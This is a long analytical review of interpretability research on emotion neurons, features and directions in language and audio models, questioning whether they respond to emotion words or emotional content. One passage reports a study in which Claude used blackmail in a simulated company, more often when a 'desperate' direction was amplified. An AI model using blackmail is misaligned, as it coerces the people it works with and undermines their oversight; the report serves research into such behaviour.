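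In Qwen, the circuits succeeded in only 66% of cases on average, even at twice the strength. The rate was 100% for disgust but 18% for anger. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to negative emotions under the simpler method to safety training. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why the circuits always succeeded for disgust, which is also a negative emotion.

### The emotion word in the instruction

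The scenario texts contain no explicit emotion words, but the instruction does. To get an angry reply, Wang and colleagues used a system message (a general instruction that precedes the user's text) that began "Always reply in anger". For the other emotions, they replaced "anger" with that emotion's name. Subtracting the shared text does not remove the emotion word, because it is the only part of the input that varies between the six cases.

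The public summary of *Do LLMs “Feel”?* is therefore wrong to claim that differences in activation can come only from the emotion mechanism, not the input. They could come from the word "anger" in the instruction, from the model's preparation to write angrily, or from both.

A linear probe could separate the emotion vectors perfectly from the first layer on, which suggests that the word has at least some influence. At that point the model has had one attention step to bring information from the instruction to the last token, and the simplest information that would separate the six cases is which emotion word was used. Later layers may well turn the word into something more abstract.

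The circuits produced angry replies without an instruction, so the added activations clearly carry something that can make a reply angry. But the instruction "Always reply in anger" can also do this, and an internal trace of it might have the same effect. The judge looked for a matching style, so replies that used many anger words could also pass. The circuits' success therefore doesn't settle whether they respond to meaning or to words. A better control would be to elicit angry replies without naming anger, for example by asking the model to speak as someone whose brother has stolen from him, and check whether the same neurons and directions emerge.

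### Sparse features as an alternative

Shu and colleagues studied sparse autoencoder features, which are supposed to have clearer meanings than neurons, in seven open models. They used 9,870 texts that people had written about their own emotions. In each model, they looked for features that, when set to zero, changed the score of one emotion label much more than the others.

They ended up with an average of 3.3 features per layer for each emotion, or 251 per model. Fear depended on the fewest features, each with a strong effect. Disgust depended on more features, which had weaker effects and were often active together with anger features. Removing the disgust features from any one layer changed the model's answer less often than removing those for other emotions. But when Lee and colleagues masked emotion neurons in the smaller Llama, they impaired disgust the most. So how distributed an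 emotion appears seems to depend on the texts and the choice of unit.

The study also tested how features in different layers are related. When the researchers removed an emotion's features in one layer but reset its next group of features to their normal values, the label's score recovered 73% to 105% of the loss for fear and 51% to 75% for disgust. The earlier features seem to act largely through the later ones. Counting selective units in every layer may therefore count the same signal many times as it passes through the model.

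Sparse features don't avoid the lexical problem, as Ma and colleagues' insertion tests for reasoning features showed. Shu and colleagues measured activity just before the model named an emotion, and chose features by their effect on that name. In the final layers, a feature that simply makes the word "fear" more likely would qualify for selection. To check for lexical shortcuts, they removed texts containing words or two-word phrases that strongly predicted a label. Adjusting the strength of the features still improved the models' average score for emotion recognition, from 0.54 to 0.65. The most obvious words are therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but rarer emotion words could remain, and the check didn't test what each feature responds to.

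### Zeroing and weakening neurons

Masking studies also have to choose a value for the masked neurons, and zero isn't necessarily neutral. If a neuron's activation is normally near 0.8 on all texts, setting it to zero removes a constant contribution that later layers may rely on. The model might then predict one label more often for reasons unrelated to emotion, which could raise accuracy on texts with that label.

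Zheng and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy after zeroing to compensation. They also tried replacing each selected neuron's activation with the average of the unselected neurons in its layer. Accuracy rose for four emotions and fell only slightly for sadness and surprise. They suggest this method leaves some useful information intact. But the average of other neurons may be a very unusual value for the selected neuron, so this replacement isn't neutral either. The neuron's own average across many texts would be a more natural choice.

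Their adaptive method weakens each selected neuron according to this formula:

*n*′ = *n* × (1 − *α* × *A* / *A*_max).

Here *A* is the neuron's average activation, *A*_max is the maximum and *α* sets the strength. If *α* is 0.5 and *A* is 80% of *A*_max, an activation of 2 becomes 1.2.

This method lowered accuracy for every emotion. That may be because weakening neurons avoids compensation, or because the method selects ten times as many neurons as the entropy rule does. Some of these neurons are *less* active on the target emotion, because the ranking ignores the sign of the difference in activation. To show that gentler masking matters, Zheng and colleagues would have to compare zeroing and weakening the same neurons. They also report no test of the same procedure on random neurons, which might lower accuracy too if the masking kept getting stronger until the model's performance broke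 down.

### A masking test for words and content

Even perfect masking can't distinguish words from content if the test texts contain both. Suppose a model has one group of neurons that detects anger words and another that detects angry content, and it answers correctly if either group works. Masking would then give these results:

| Test text | Mask word detectors | Mask content detectors | Mask both |
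|---|---|---|---|
| Angry content with anger words | correct | correct | wrong |
| Angry content without anger words | correct | wrong | wrong |

On ordinary angry text, masking either group alone leaves the score unchanged, which could lead a researcher to dismiss both. If high confidence instead required both groups, masking either one would lower accuracy, and the researcher still couldn't tell them apart. The researcher can tell them apart only on the text without anger words, because a neuron that detects anger words should already be near zero there, so zeroing it can hardly change the answer.

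The selected neurons therefore need testing on matched texts with and without emotion words. Random neurons from the same layers, with similar activity and a similar overall influence on the output, would provide a baseline. Suppose masking the selected neurons lowers accuracy by 30 points on texts with anger words and 2 points on texts without them, while masking the random neurons lowers it by 2 points on both. The selected neurons then matter for text with anger words but not for anger conveyed without them. If masking the selected neurons instead lowered accuracy by 20 points on the texts without anger words, that would rule out the possibility that they detect only those words.

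However, that loss could come from neurons that help the model produce the answer "anger" regardless of what it has understood. Having the model answer with an arbitrary letter for each emotion, and changing the letters between trials, would help exclude neurons that only promote the word "anger". A further check is to mask the neurons while the model labels sentences such as "She felt no anger about the delay". If masking makes the model less likely to mislabel these sentences as angry, the neurons were probably responding to the word "anger".

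Neither Lee and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues compared their masked neurons on matched texts of this kind. Wang and colleagues had suitable scenarios, but their masking experiment kept the emotion's name in the instruction.

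## Whether emotion coding survives when emotion words are removed

A model that detected emotions only from emotion words would not detect them in text without those words. Keeman tested this in *Whether, Not Which*, using stories that convey emotions through events and behaviour. The experiment measured whole layers, not individual neurons.

### Two sets of texts

The texts cover eight emotions from the psychologist Robert Plutchik's list: ecstasy, admiration, terror, amazement, grief, loathing, rage and vigilance. The first set has 80 texts with emotion words, ten per emotion, from crowd-enVENT, the collection of personal accounts that Tak and colleagues used. The second set has 96 vignettes, short third-person stories that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote without naming or describing anyone's feelings. Each emotion has four vignettes on each of three topics. Grief, for example, appears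 in stories about a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. Another 96 stories cover the same topics without emotional content.

The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In each prompt, Keeman gave the model two worked examples and then asked it for the emotion in the text. Keeman recorded the activations at the colon after "Answer", the last token before the model's reply, and trained linear probes on them at every layer. Some probes separated emotional vignettes from neutral stories, and others sorted texts into the eight emotions. The following AUROCs are for the residual stream at each model's best layer.

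| Model | Emotional or neutral, without emotion words | Which of eight emotions, with emotion words | Which of eight emotions, without emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

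The probes distinguished emotional vignettes from neutral stories almost perfectly, reaching that level between layers 3 and 6. The emotion words in the worked examples don't explain this result. When Keeman removed those words and tested Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the AUROC stayed at 1.000 for separating emotional from neutral text and rose slightly for telling the eight emotions apart.

Sorting the vignettes by emotion was harder, particularly in the smallest models. Keeman gives the chance level for this task as 0.125, which is the chance accuracy for eight equally common emotions, but chance AUROC is 0.5. The scores are therefore closer to chance than he suggests, though still high. Each emotion has 12 vignettes, so the other seven have 84 in total. On average, a grief vignette would score lower on grief than about 5.6 of those 84 at an AUROC of 0.933, and lower than about one at 0.989.

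Keeman infers two separate processes from the difference between the two tasks. "Affect reception" detects that something emotional is happening and doesn't need emotion words. "Emotion categorization" identifies which emotion it is and partly depends on those words. But one imperfect process could produce the same difference, because it is easier to tell 96 emotional stories from 96 neutral ones than to tell eight emotions apart with 12 examples of each.

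The drop between the last two columns isn't necessarily due to the missing emotion words either. The crowd-enVENT accounts are mostly brief, and members of the public wrote them about their own lives. The vignettes average 116 words, and one psychologist wrote all of them in the third person. Any of these differences could make emotions harder to classify. Removing the emotion words from the crowd-enVENT accounts would be a cleaner comparison.

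### The words that remain

Keeman checked the vignettes against lists of 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, and about 35 words each for positive and negative feeling. He reports in one passage that the "overwhelming majority" contained no listed emotion word, and in another that none did. A vignette with no listed words can still contain words that often accompany an emotion without naming it, such as "urn", which occurs largely in texts about death. A model could use that association to identify grief without inferring why someone has set a place at the table for a person who has died.

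Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect*, released in April 2026, is a larger collection that can be used to estimate how much such words reveal about a text's emotion. Its 480 texts, which include the original vignettes, comprise 192 vignettes on six topics, a matched neutral version of each vignette, 48 milder vignettes, and 48 vivid texts without emotion. Keeman presents the collection as a tool for other researchers and reports no new measurements of activations in language models, but he did test the texts with three standard programs.

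VADER adds up fixed positive and negative values for the words in a text. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links about 14,000 words to emotions and to positive or negative feeling. The third program, a version of DistilRoBERTa, is a small transformer trained to classify emotions, so it takes context into account. For each program, Keeman reports *U*, the number of pairs in which a vignette scores higher than a neutral text. Dividing *U* by the 192 × 192 = 36,864 possible pairs gives the AUROC. For VADER, *U* is 11,500.5, so the vignette scores higher (more positive) in 31% of pairs and lower in 69%.

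| Program | What it measures | AUROC, vignettes against neutral versions |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | Negative overall sentiment | 0.69 |
| NRC Emotion Lexicon | Share of negative words | 0.61 |
| DistilRoBERTa | Probability that the text is emotional | 0.73 |

VADER, which scores text mostly by looking up words, separates the vignettes from their neutral versions almost as well as the program that reads them in context. Keeman replies that VADER is responding to the situation, not to leaked emotion words. None of the 441 strongly positive or negative words it found, which include "hand", "block", "clean" and "died", names an emotion. For six of the eight emotions, the typical VADER score has the wrong sign. For example, it is slightly positive for rage and negative for amazement.

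This is a good answer to the objection that emotion words remained in the texts. But the probes could still have relied on the other words, because a probe that only has to separate emotional from neutral text can use "died" without identifying which emotion it suggests. A program trained on the word counts of these texts would probably do better than VADER, whose word scores are fixed in advance. Keeman doesn't report such a baseline, so it is unclear how close word counts alone would come to the perfect AUROC.

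DistilRoBERTa labeled the emotion correctly in only 5.2% of the vignettes (10 of 192), compared with 82.5% of a sample of crowd-enVENT accounts with emotion words. Keeman takes the low figure as further evidence that a model can detect emotion without identifying it. However, DistilRoBERTa gave the vignettes an average probability of 0.439 of being emotional, which presumably leaves 0.561 for "neutral". It must often have labeled them "neutral", which is always wrong for these texts. This would explain why its accuracy was below the chance level of 14.3%, and it means the figure is weak evidence of whether DistilRoBERTa could distinguish rage from grief if it had to choose between them.

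### Vivid writing, people and sentence length

Keeman acknowledges that the first neutral stories were plainer than the emotional vignettes, so the probes might have learned to recognise vivid writing. To test this, he wrote 24 vivid but neutral descriptions of subjects such as watchmaking, cave formations and a salt flat. They match the vignettes in sensory detail and sentence structure and are almost as long. The probe's estimated probability that a text was emotional averaged 0.04 for the vivid neutral descriptions and 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. The highest for any of the neutral descriptions was 0.34, for the salt flat. Keeman reports this test only for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct.

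Vivid writing alone therefore can't explain the result. But the vivid descriptions have no relationships between people and nothing at stake, while the neutral stories have people but little vivid detail. Only the emotional vignettes have both people and vivid detail, and a probe that responded to that combination would have given the same scores. A vivid description of two colleagues calmly repairing a clock would help rule this out. Stakes are harder to separate from emotion, because readers infer the father's rage from what his brother has taken. A probe that responds to high stakes may be responding to part of what makes a story emotional.

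The average score for the vivid descriptions also fell, from 0.32 at layer 0 to below 0.17 by layer 7 and 0.04 at layer 10. Yet the probes separating emotional from neutral text had already reached an AUROC of 1.000 at layer 4. The early probes probably still relied in part on features that emotional text shares with vivid neutral writing, which weakens the claim that models detect emotion in their first few layers.

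Keeman attributes the layer 0 scores to vocabulary because he describes this layer as the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any processing. But the recorded token is a colon in every prompt, so its embedding is always the same, and a probe on it would give every text the same score. Either his layer 0 already includes an attention step, or the activations come from another position in the prompt.

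The experiment didn't vary sentence structure independently of emotion, so it can't test whether sentence frames explain the results. In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman describes the matched pairs as preserving sentence structure, but the two stories in his example are structured differently. The story about the stolen college fund has eight sentences in 82 words and ends with three short ones, in which the father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. The neutral version has six sentences in 81 words and ends with one long sentence about updating a spreadsheet. If tense stories tend to have shorter sentences than calm ones, a probe could use sentence length to tell them apart. The third-person stories do exclude first-person frames such as "I am so ___ that ___", unless they appear in dialogue.

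### Transferring probes and activations

A probe that relied entirely on emotion words should fail on texts that don't contain them. Keeman trained eight-emotion probes on the texts with emotion words and tested them on the vignettes. Their AUROC ranged from 0.809 in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to 0.943 in the base version of Gemma, well above chance. This is his best evidence that the same information is present with and without emotion words. It also makes it less likely that the probes relied on style, because a probe that had learned the style of first-person accounts would find little of it in third-person stories.

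Probes trained on the vignettes transferred better, with AUROCs of 0.924 to 0.961 on the texts with emotion words. Keeman argues that these probes had learned a "purer" emotion signal, but the texts with emotion words are also easier to classify. A fairer comparison is how far each transferred probe's AUROC falls below that of a probe trained on the set being tested. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, this gap is 0.124 on the vignettes and 0.075 on the texts with emotion words, so some of the asymmetry remains. In three of the four larger models, the two gaps differ by less than 0.01.

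Successful transfer could still depend on associations between words, if the model's vector for "grief" lies close to those for "funeral" and "urn". The probe, applied at the colon after "Answer", could also be detecting the emotion word the model is about to produce. The model would still have to infer the emotion from the story, but this wouldn't show that anything in the model responds to emotional content while reading.

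In his activation patching experiments, Keeman copied activations from one text to another at this position and counted a success when the model's answer moved towards the emotion of the source text. In the three models he tabulates, this worked in 75% to 87.5% of cases between texts with emotion words and in 44.6% to 62.5% between vignettes, against a chance level of 12.5%. The vignette result is more relevant because neither vignette contains an emotion word. These rates are for the best layer in each model, which inflates them somewhat.

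Keeman also copied activations from texts with emotion words into vignettes. This succeeded in up to 87.5% of cases when both texts conveyed the same emotion, and in all 17 cases when they conveyed different emotions. He concludes that the copied activations transfer only a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then correctly identifies the emotion in the vignette.

That conclusion contradicts his definition of success. If he copies activations from a rage text into a grief vignette, his definition counts the patch as a success when the answer moves towards rage. He repeats this definition in the caption of the results figure. Under it, 17 successes out of 17 would mean that the patch transferred the specific emotion and that the model did not correctly identify the emotion in the vignette. His conclusion would follow only if he had counted answers of "grief" as successes.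 Until it is clear which he counted, the result can't support a separation between detecting emotion and identifying it. The test with matching emotions doesn't help, because both definitions count the same answers as successes there, and it has only eight pairs.

Keeman also switched off one layer's attention output at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, removing it at layer 9 lowered accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and 91.7% on vignettes. He counts a layer as critical if removing its attention output lowers accuracy by more than 20%. One of this model's 16 attention layers was critical for texts with emotion words, and 12 were critical for vignettes. In the larger models, at most one layer was critical for either set.

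He suggests that emotion words give a small model a shortcut, and that without them it has to combine information across many layers. This is plausible, but almost any disturbance will do more damage when a model is already close to giving the wrong answer. To tell these explanations apart, he could compare vignettes and accounts for which the intact model was equally confident.

### Topic and human readers

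The vignettes for each emotion cover several topics, so researchers can check whether a model groups them by emotion or by topic. For each of six models and eight emotions, Keeman tested whether vignettes about the same emotion on different topics were more similar than vignettes about different emotions. None of the 48 results remained significant after he corrected for multiple testing. The two lowest uncorrected *p*-values, both for grief, were 0.004 and 0.006. By chance alone, 48 tests would produce an average of about 0.5 *p*-values below 0.01.

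Keeman replies that the tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size he observed, so the null results don't show that the grouping is absent. He is right, but such low power also means that his main control for topic provides little support. The probes don't provide it either, because he used ordinary cross-validation, which trains a probe on some vignettes about a topic and tests it on others about the same topic. The probe could therefore learn that stories about funerals are labelled "grief". A stricter test would use a topic left out of training, and the larger set of vignettes would allow this.

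Activations also clustered more by text set than by emotion in four of the six models. Keeman measured this with silhouette scores, which are higher when items are close to their own group and far from others. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the score was 0.129 for text set and 0.040 for emotion. The exceptions were Llama 3 8B Instruct and the base version of Gemma, where the scores were slightly higher for emotion. The stronger clustering by text set may reflect the presence of emotion words or, equally, the difference between brief personal accounts and longer stories. Keeman describes this part of the study as exploratory.

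A simpler uncertainty is whether people agree on the emotions in the vignettes. Keeman wrote them all and had no panel of readers check them. Many readers might see anger in a story meant to convey loathing, in which case it would be reasonable for a probe to confuse the two. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much of the drop in the eight-emotion task comes from ambiguous stories.

He acknowledges this limitation and plans a study with several clinicians. In the meantime, he points to the check against word lists, the range of topics and the public release of the texts. He also argues that the probes' near-perfect detection confirms that the models represent the vignettes as emotional. This argument is circular, because the vignettes are supposed to test whether the probes detect emotion.

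### What the result rules out

Keeman declares the keyword-spotting hypothesis, that emotion circuits merely detect words, "falsified". His evidence against it is strong if the hypothesis means that the models register emotion only through emotion words. The probes work on vignettes, and probes trained on texts with emotion words still work when those words are absent. But the evidence does not rule out a broader lexical explanation, in which the models rely on the associations of words such as "urn", "died" and "withdrawal".

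The result doesn't show what individual emotion neurons respond to. A probe on a whole layer could succeed on a vignette about loathing because some neurons in it respond to disgusting events, even if the neurons that Lee and colleagues selected respond only to words like "revolting".

Keeman trained probes on feed-forward outputs, but each output sums the contributions of all the neurons in a layer, so it doesn't show which neurons were active. His statement that the circuits Lee and colleagues report "are real" therefore goes beyond his evidence. He could test it by running the vignettes through the model and recording the neurons they selected. He would have to switch from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the version they searched.

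### Did every earlier study use emotion words?

Keeman charges that earlier studies all marked emotions with explicit words, and this includes Tak and colleagues' study, which used crowd-enVENT. But the two crowd-enVENT examples that Tak and colleagues quote contain no emotion words. One writer reported pride with "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", and another reported fear with "A housemate came at me with a knife".

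The collection's purpose also makes it unlikely that every account names the emotion. In *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) asked people to describe an event that had caused them to feel a given emotion, then asked other people to infer the emotion from some of the descriptions. Troiano and colleagues stress in their abstract that a description of an event can convey an emotion without naming it. *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020) explicitly focused on such texts and raised much the same worry as Keeman, that emotion classifiers may learn word associations without interpreting events.

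The accuracy figures suggest that many accounts do not name the emotion explicitly. Tak and colleagues report that readers identified the writer's emotion about half the time, where chance was about 7%. Readers should have done much better if most accounts had contained the emotion's name, unless they saw versions with the names removed. The language models were right for roughly 40% or more of the accounts. DistilRoBERTa was right for 82.5% of the accounts that Keeman selected because they contained emotion words. It had fewer labels to choose from, but his selection still seems far more explicit than the collection as a whole.

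He also doesn't explain how he found the ten texts for anticipation, one of the eight emotions in the set with emotion words. Anticipation isn't among the 13 labels that Troiano and colleagues give for the collection.

Still, Tak and colleagues don't mention removing emotion words when describing their data, and their focus on correctly labelled accounts probably favoured explicit ones. Keeman's claim therefore doesn't hold for every text, and Wang and colleagues' scenarios are another exception. But it is a reasonable criticism of Tak and colleagues' design, which doesn't separate accounts with emotion words from those without. The quickest way to settle the question for crowd-enVENT would be to count the accounts that name an emotion, then repeat the analysis on the others.

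One of Tak and colleagues' experiments suggests that emotion coding involves more than emotion labels. The writers had also rated the events on what psychologists call appraisals, such as how pleasant an event was and whether someone else was responsible for it. The researchers found a direction in Llama 3.2 1B for each appraisal and added or subtracted it at layer 9. The model answered "anger" more often when they strengthened the direction for another person's responsibility and "guilt" more often when they weakened it, as psychological theory predicts.

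A direction for emotion words would not obviously track who caused an event. But angry writers usually blame someone else, so a direction for who caused an event could overlap with one for anger vocabulary. The researchers removed what each appraisal direction shared with the other appraisals, but not what it shared with the emotions. They also acknowledge that appraisals may correlate with emotions in the model without causing its answers.

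### Emotion directions in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, report 171 emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are directions in the model's activations, not neurons. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes one of the study's main results, from a simulated company in which Claude used blackmail in 22% of cases. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" direction and suppressed the "calm" direction, and fell to 0% when they did the opposite.

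Blackmail is a complex action, so it is unlikely that these directions only promote emotion words in the output. The result is weaker evidence about whether they respond to meaning or to words in the input. Strengthening the desperation direction might act like telling Claude in the prompt that it is desperate, which could also change its behaviour. To show that the direction responds to content, researchers would have to measure it on texts that describe desperate situations without naming the emotion, and on texts that mention desperation in calm situations.

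Goldenberg and Gross accept that the directions track emotional significance in a conversation but dispute that they amount to emotions. In people, they argue, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and brain studies haven't found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. They consider Claude's stable directions closer to "abstract semantic representations" of emotion concepts. If they are right, the directions respond to content and not just to words, because a representation of the concept of fear would respond to more than the word "fear". But this is their interpretation of the Anthropic results, not a separate test.

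### Agreement between small models

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, again studied directions, and asked whether different models arrange emotions in the same way. The study covers 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from each of six families. Jeong gave each model short third-person passages about 21 categories, such as "hopeful", "hostile" and "neutral". To get a direction for each category, Jeong averaged the activations at the last token and subtracted the average for all 21. Jeong then used the similarities between all 210 pairs of directions to describe how the model arranges the emotions.

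Rank correlations between the maps ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across five of the six families. The exception was the base version of Gemma 3 1B, whose map correlated at only about 0.20 with those of the other models. Its activation vectors all point in nearly the same direction, and Jeong warns that cosine similarity becomes unreliable in such cases. Some of the similarities in Keeman's study may be unreliable for the same reason, since activations for different emotions had average similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in four of the five models he lists. Every prompt ended with the same question and colon, which may account for much of that similarity.

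The strong agreement between families doesn't show that the directions represent emotional content. All the models read the same passages, and Jeong's description of them doesn't mention a ban on emotion words. If the passages for "nervous" and "anxious" share vocabulary, every model could place the two close together for that reason alone. Comparing the maps with one based only on word overlap between the passages would show how much of the agreement word overlap explains.

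Jeong examines confounds in how researchers extract directions. One method uses activations from passages that a model reads, and the other uses activations from stories it writes. The maps from the two methods correlated at only 0.091 in Mistral 7B and 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing details of the writing method, such as the number of stories or the token at which Jeong took the activations, reduced the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.03. Storing the model's numbers with 8 bits instead of 16 also changed the maps, which correlated with the originals at 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama.

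Two studies of the same model can find very different emotion directions even if both used suitable texts. A comparison between texts with and without emotion words is therefore most trustworthy within a single study that keeps the model, token position and precision the same. Keeman's experiment meets that condition, since he used one prompt format and 16-bit precision throughout.

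## Whether emotion coding survives when words stay fixed or the language changes

A text's vocabulary can reveal its emotion even when it contains no emotion words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a test on stories written under instructions not to name the emotion or use a synonym. The test reduced each story to the average of its words' fixed vectors, which ignores word order and context. These averages were enough to identify the correct emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

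Two other controls don't depend on a list of banned words. One changes the emotion while keeping the words the same. The other translates the text into another language, which preserves the emotion but changes the vocabulary and much of the grammar. Four idealised neurons would respond as follows.

| What the neuron responds to | Same words, anger replaced by another emotion | Same anger, another language |
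|---|---|---|
| The word "furious" | no change | becomes inactive |
| Anger words in every language | no change | stays active |
| An English sentence frame | no change | mostly becomes inactive |
| Angry content | becomes less active | stays active |

Keeping the words fixed distinguishes a response to angry content from all three alternatives, but it is hard to change the emotion of a written sentence without changing its words. Speech makes this easier, because an actor can say "It's eleven o'clock" in an angry, sad or happy voice.

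### Emotion neurons in models that process speech

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, searched three open models that accept recorded speech: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. The models heard a clip and chose the speaker's emotion from five numbered options. Using only clips that a model had classified correctly, the researchers measured how often each neuron's gate was above zero for each emotion. They then compared four rules for selecting neurons:

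- The frequency rule takes the neurons that are active most often for an emotion.
- The entropy rule is the one that Lee and colleagues used.
- The deviation rule takes the neurons whose activation probability for an emotion differs most from their average over all emotions, in either direction.
- The margin rule subtracts a neuron's second-highest activation probability from its highest.

For each emotion, Zhao and colleagues zeroed the top 0.5% of neurons under each rule. The table below shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three datasets. The first number in each cell is for the emotion whose neurons they zeroed, and the second is for the other emotions.

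| Selection rule | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −7.62 / −7.33 | 0.27 / −0.55 | −34.62 / −35.30 |
| Entropy | 1.04 / 0.04 | −0.81 / −0.92 | −6.49 / −1.88 |
| Deviation | −13.09 / 0.19 | −13.63 / −1.27 | −15.17 / −1.96 |
| Margin | −13.50 / 1.75 | −11.65 / 0.44 | −14.63 / 0.70 |
| Random neurons | 0.32 | −0.51 | −0.13 |

The deviation and margin rules found neurons that matter mainly for one emotion. This masking evidence is better than any that exists for text because it includes a random baseline, which Lee and colleagues lacked. The entropy rule found almost nothing in two of the three models, so whether a study finds emotion neurons can depend on the rule it uses.

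The rules disagree, for example, about two hypothetical neurons. One is active at 5% of tokens in angry clips and 0.2% in all others, and the other is active at 55% and 45%. The entropy rule ranks the first higher, while the margin rule ranks the second higher because its margin is 10 percentage points instead of 4.8. A neuron that responds to a few words is active at few tokens, so it can't have a large margin. A neuron that follows the speaker's tone could be active for most of a clip. The margin rule's success is therefore easier to explain if the neurons follow tone of voice than if they respond to individual words, though a neuron that responds to a wide vocabulary could also have a large margin.

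Zhao and colleagues also amplified the neurons. With the margin rule, this raised accuracy on the matching emotion by 1.94 to 3.35 points and lowered it on the others by 0.39 to 0.72. This could mean that the model recognises the emotion better, or just that it gives that answer more often. The selection method leaves the same doubt, because on correctly classified clips the speaker's emotion and the model's answer are always the same. A neuron that prepares the answer "anger" therefore looks identical to one that responds to an angry speaker. The researchers shuffled the option numbers for every clip, which rules out neurons that promote a particular number, but not neurons that promote the emotion's name before the model looks up its number.

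When the researchers selected neurons for an emotion on one dataset and zeroed them while testing on another, accuracy often still fell most for that emotion. The effect carried over unevenly between datasets, and least for "neutral".

### Which recordings keep the words constant

These neurons could respond to the speaker's voice, the words or both. Only recordings of the same sentence in several emotions can separate the effect of the voice from that of the words, and none of Zhao and colleagues' three datasets has that design. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) sort speech datasets by how words and voice relate. They list five with fixed, emotionally neutral sentences: CREMA-D, TESS, SAVEE, RAVDESS and the Emotion Speech Dataset. They put Zhao and colleagues' datasets, IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast, in a group where the words and voice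 broadly express the same emotion.

The lexical explanation therefore applies to the speech neurons too. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that classifiers using only the spoken words can match, and sometimes beat, those using only the sound. Chen and colleagues found a similar result for Qwen2.5-Omni, which Zhao and colleagues also studied. On the group of collections where the words and voice match, the model scored 36.4% from a transcript and 36.6% from the recording.

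The model picks up some emotional information from the voice. On the fixed neutral sentences, its accuracy was 34.0% with the recording alone, compared with 16.9% for always choosing the most common label. But when Chen and colleagues added the transcript, accuracy fell to 19.8%, perhaps because the neutral wording made the model more likely to answer "neutral".

A direct test would be to play the fixed sentences to the models and record the activity of the neurons Zhao and colleagues selected. If a neuron were consistently more active when actors said "It's eleven o'clock" angrily than when they said it sadly, neither vocabulary nor sentence structure could explain the difference.

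Even then, the neuron might not respond to anger in text. Voices convey emotion through pitch, loudness and rhythm, and a neuron tuned to loud, fast speech would not respond to written words. It might also be active when someone cheerfully shouts across a noisy street. Since these models also accept text, researchers could check whether the same neuron responds to the written story of the father whose brother emptied the college fund. If it responded to both the angry voice and the story, neither loudness nor anger words would easily explain its activity.

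### The same sentence in a different situation

An earlier word can change the emotional meaning of the text that follows, and Sofroniew and colleagues used this to test Claude's emotion directions. In two versions of one prompt, a user says that things in their marriage have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. At the word "hard" or "good", activation along the "happy" direction differed most in the early layers. During the description of the party, it hardly differed in the early layers but still differed in the late ones.

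A neuron that responds only to the current word could not produce this late difference. But the difference could still come from the earlier word "hard", because attention can carry information about that word forward to the description of the party.

Another of their prompts avoids that problem by changing only a digit. The user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the larger dose, and asks for more. The early layers showed no clear difference at the digit. In later layers, the direction for "terrified" was more active for the larger dose, especially at the last token before Claude's reply. Because neither number is an emotion word and the sentence frame stays the same, this is strong evidence that the direction responds to what the text means.

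It is less clear whose emotion the direction tracks. The user feels great, so "terrified" doesn't describe them. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret its activation as the model's assessment of the situation, but the peak just before the reply would also fit a model preparing an alarmed answer. Hong (2026) confirms in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* that changing numbers also affects emotion directions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This matters because Lee and colleagues searched a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Anyone could run the two doses through that model and record the activity of the neurons that team selected. Neither Hong's result nor Anthropic's covers those neurons, since both concern directions.

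### Negation

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared prompts in which a user said they felt an emotion with prompts in which the user said they didn't. In the early layers, activity at the emotion word was similar for both. By the late layers, it had dropped to nearly zero in the negated version but remained high in the affirmative one. In this test, then, only the early layers behave like word detectors.

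Sofroniew and colleagues point out that earlier research on sentiment found something similar. According to *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026), Tigges and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models have a single direction for positive and negative sentiment, and that it affects their predictions. But results for sentiment may not carry over fully to emotions. Khan and colleagues removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models. On tweets, the models' accuracy at judging sentiment fell by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than after equally large random changes. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were smaller and not statistically significant.

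*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) traces how "not" takes effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. Attention around layer 14, near the middle of the model, then strongly affects whether the model handles the negation correctly. A neuron in an earlier layer might therefore fail a negation test, by responding to "angry" in "not angry", even though the model as a whole understands the phrase.

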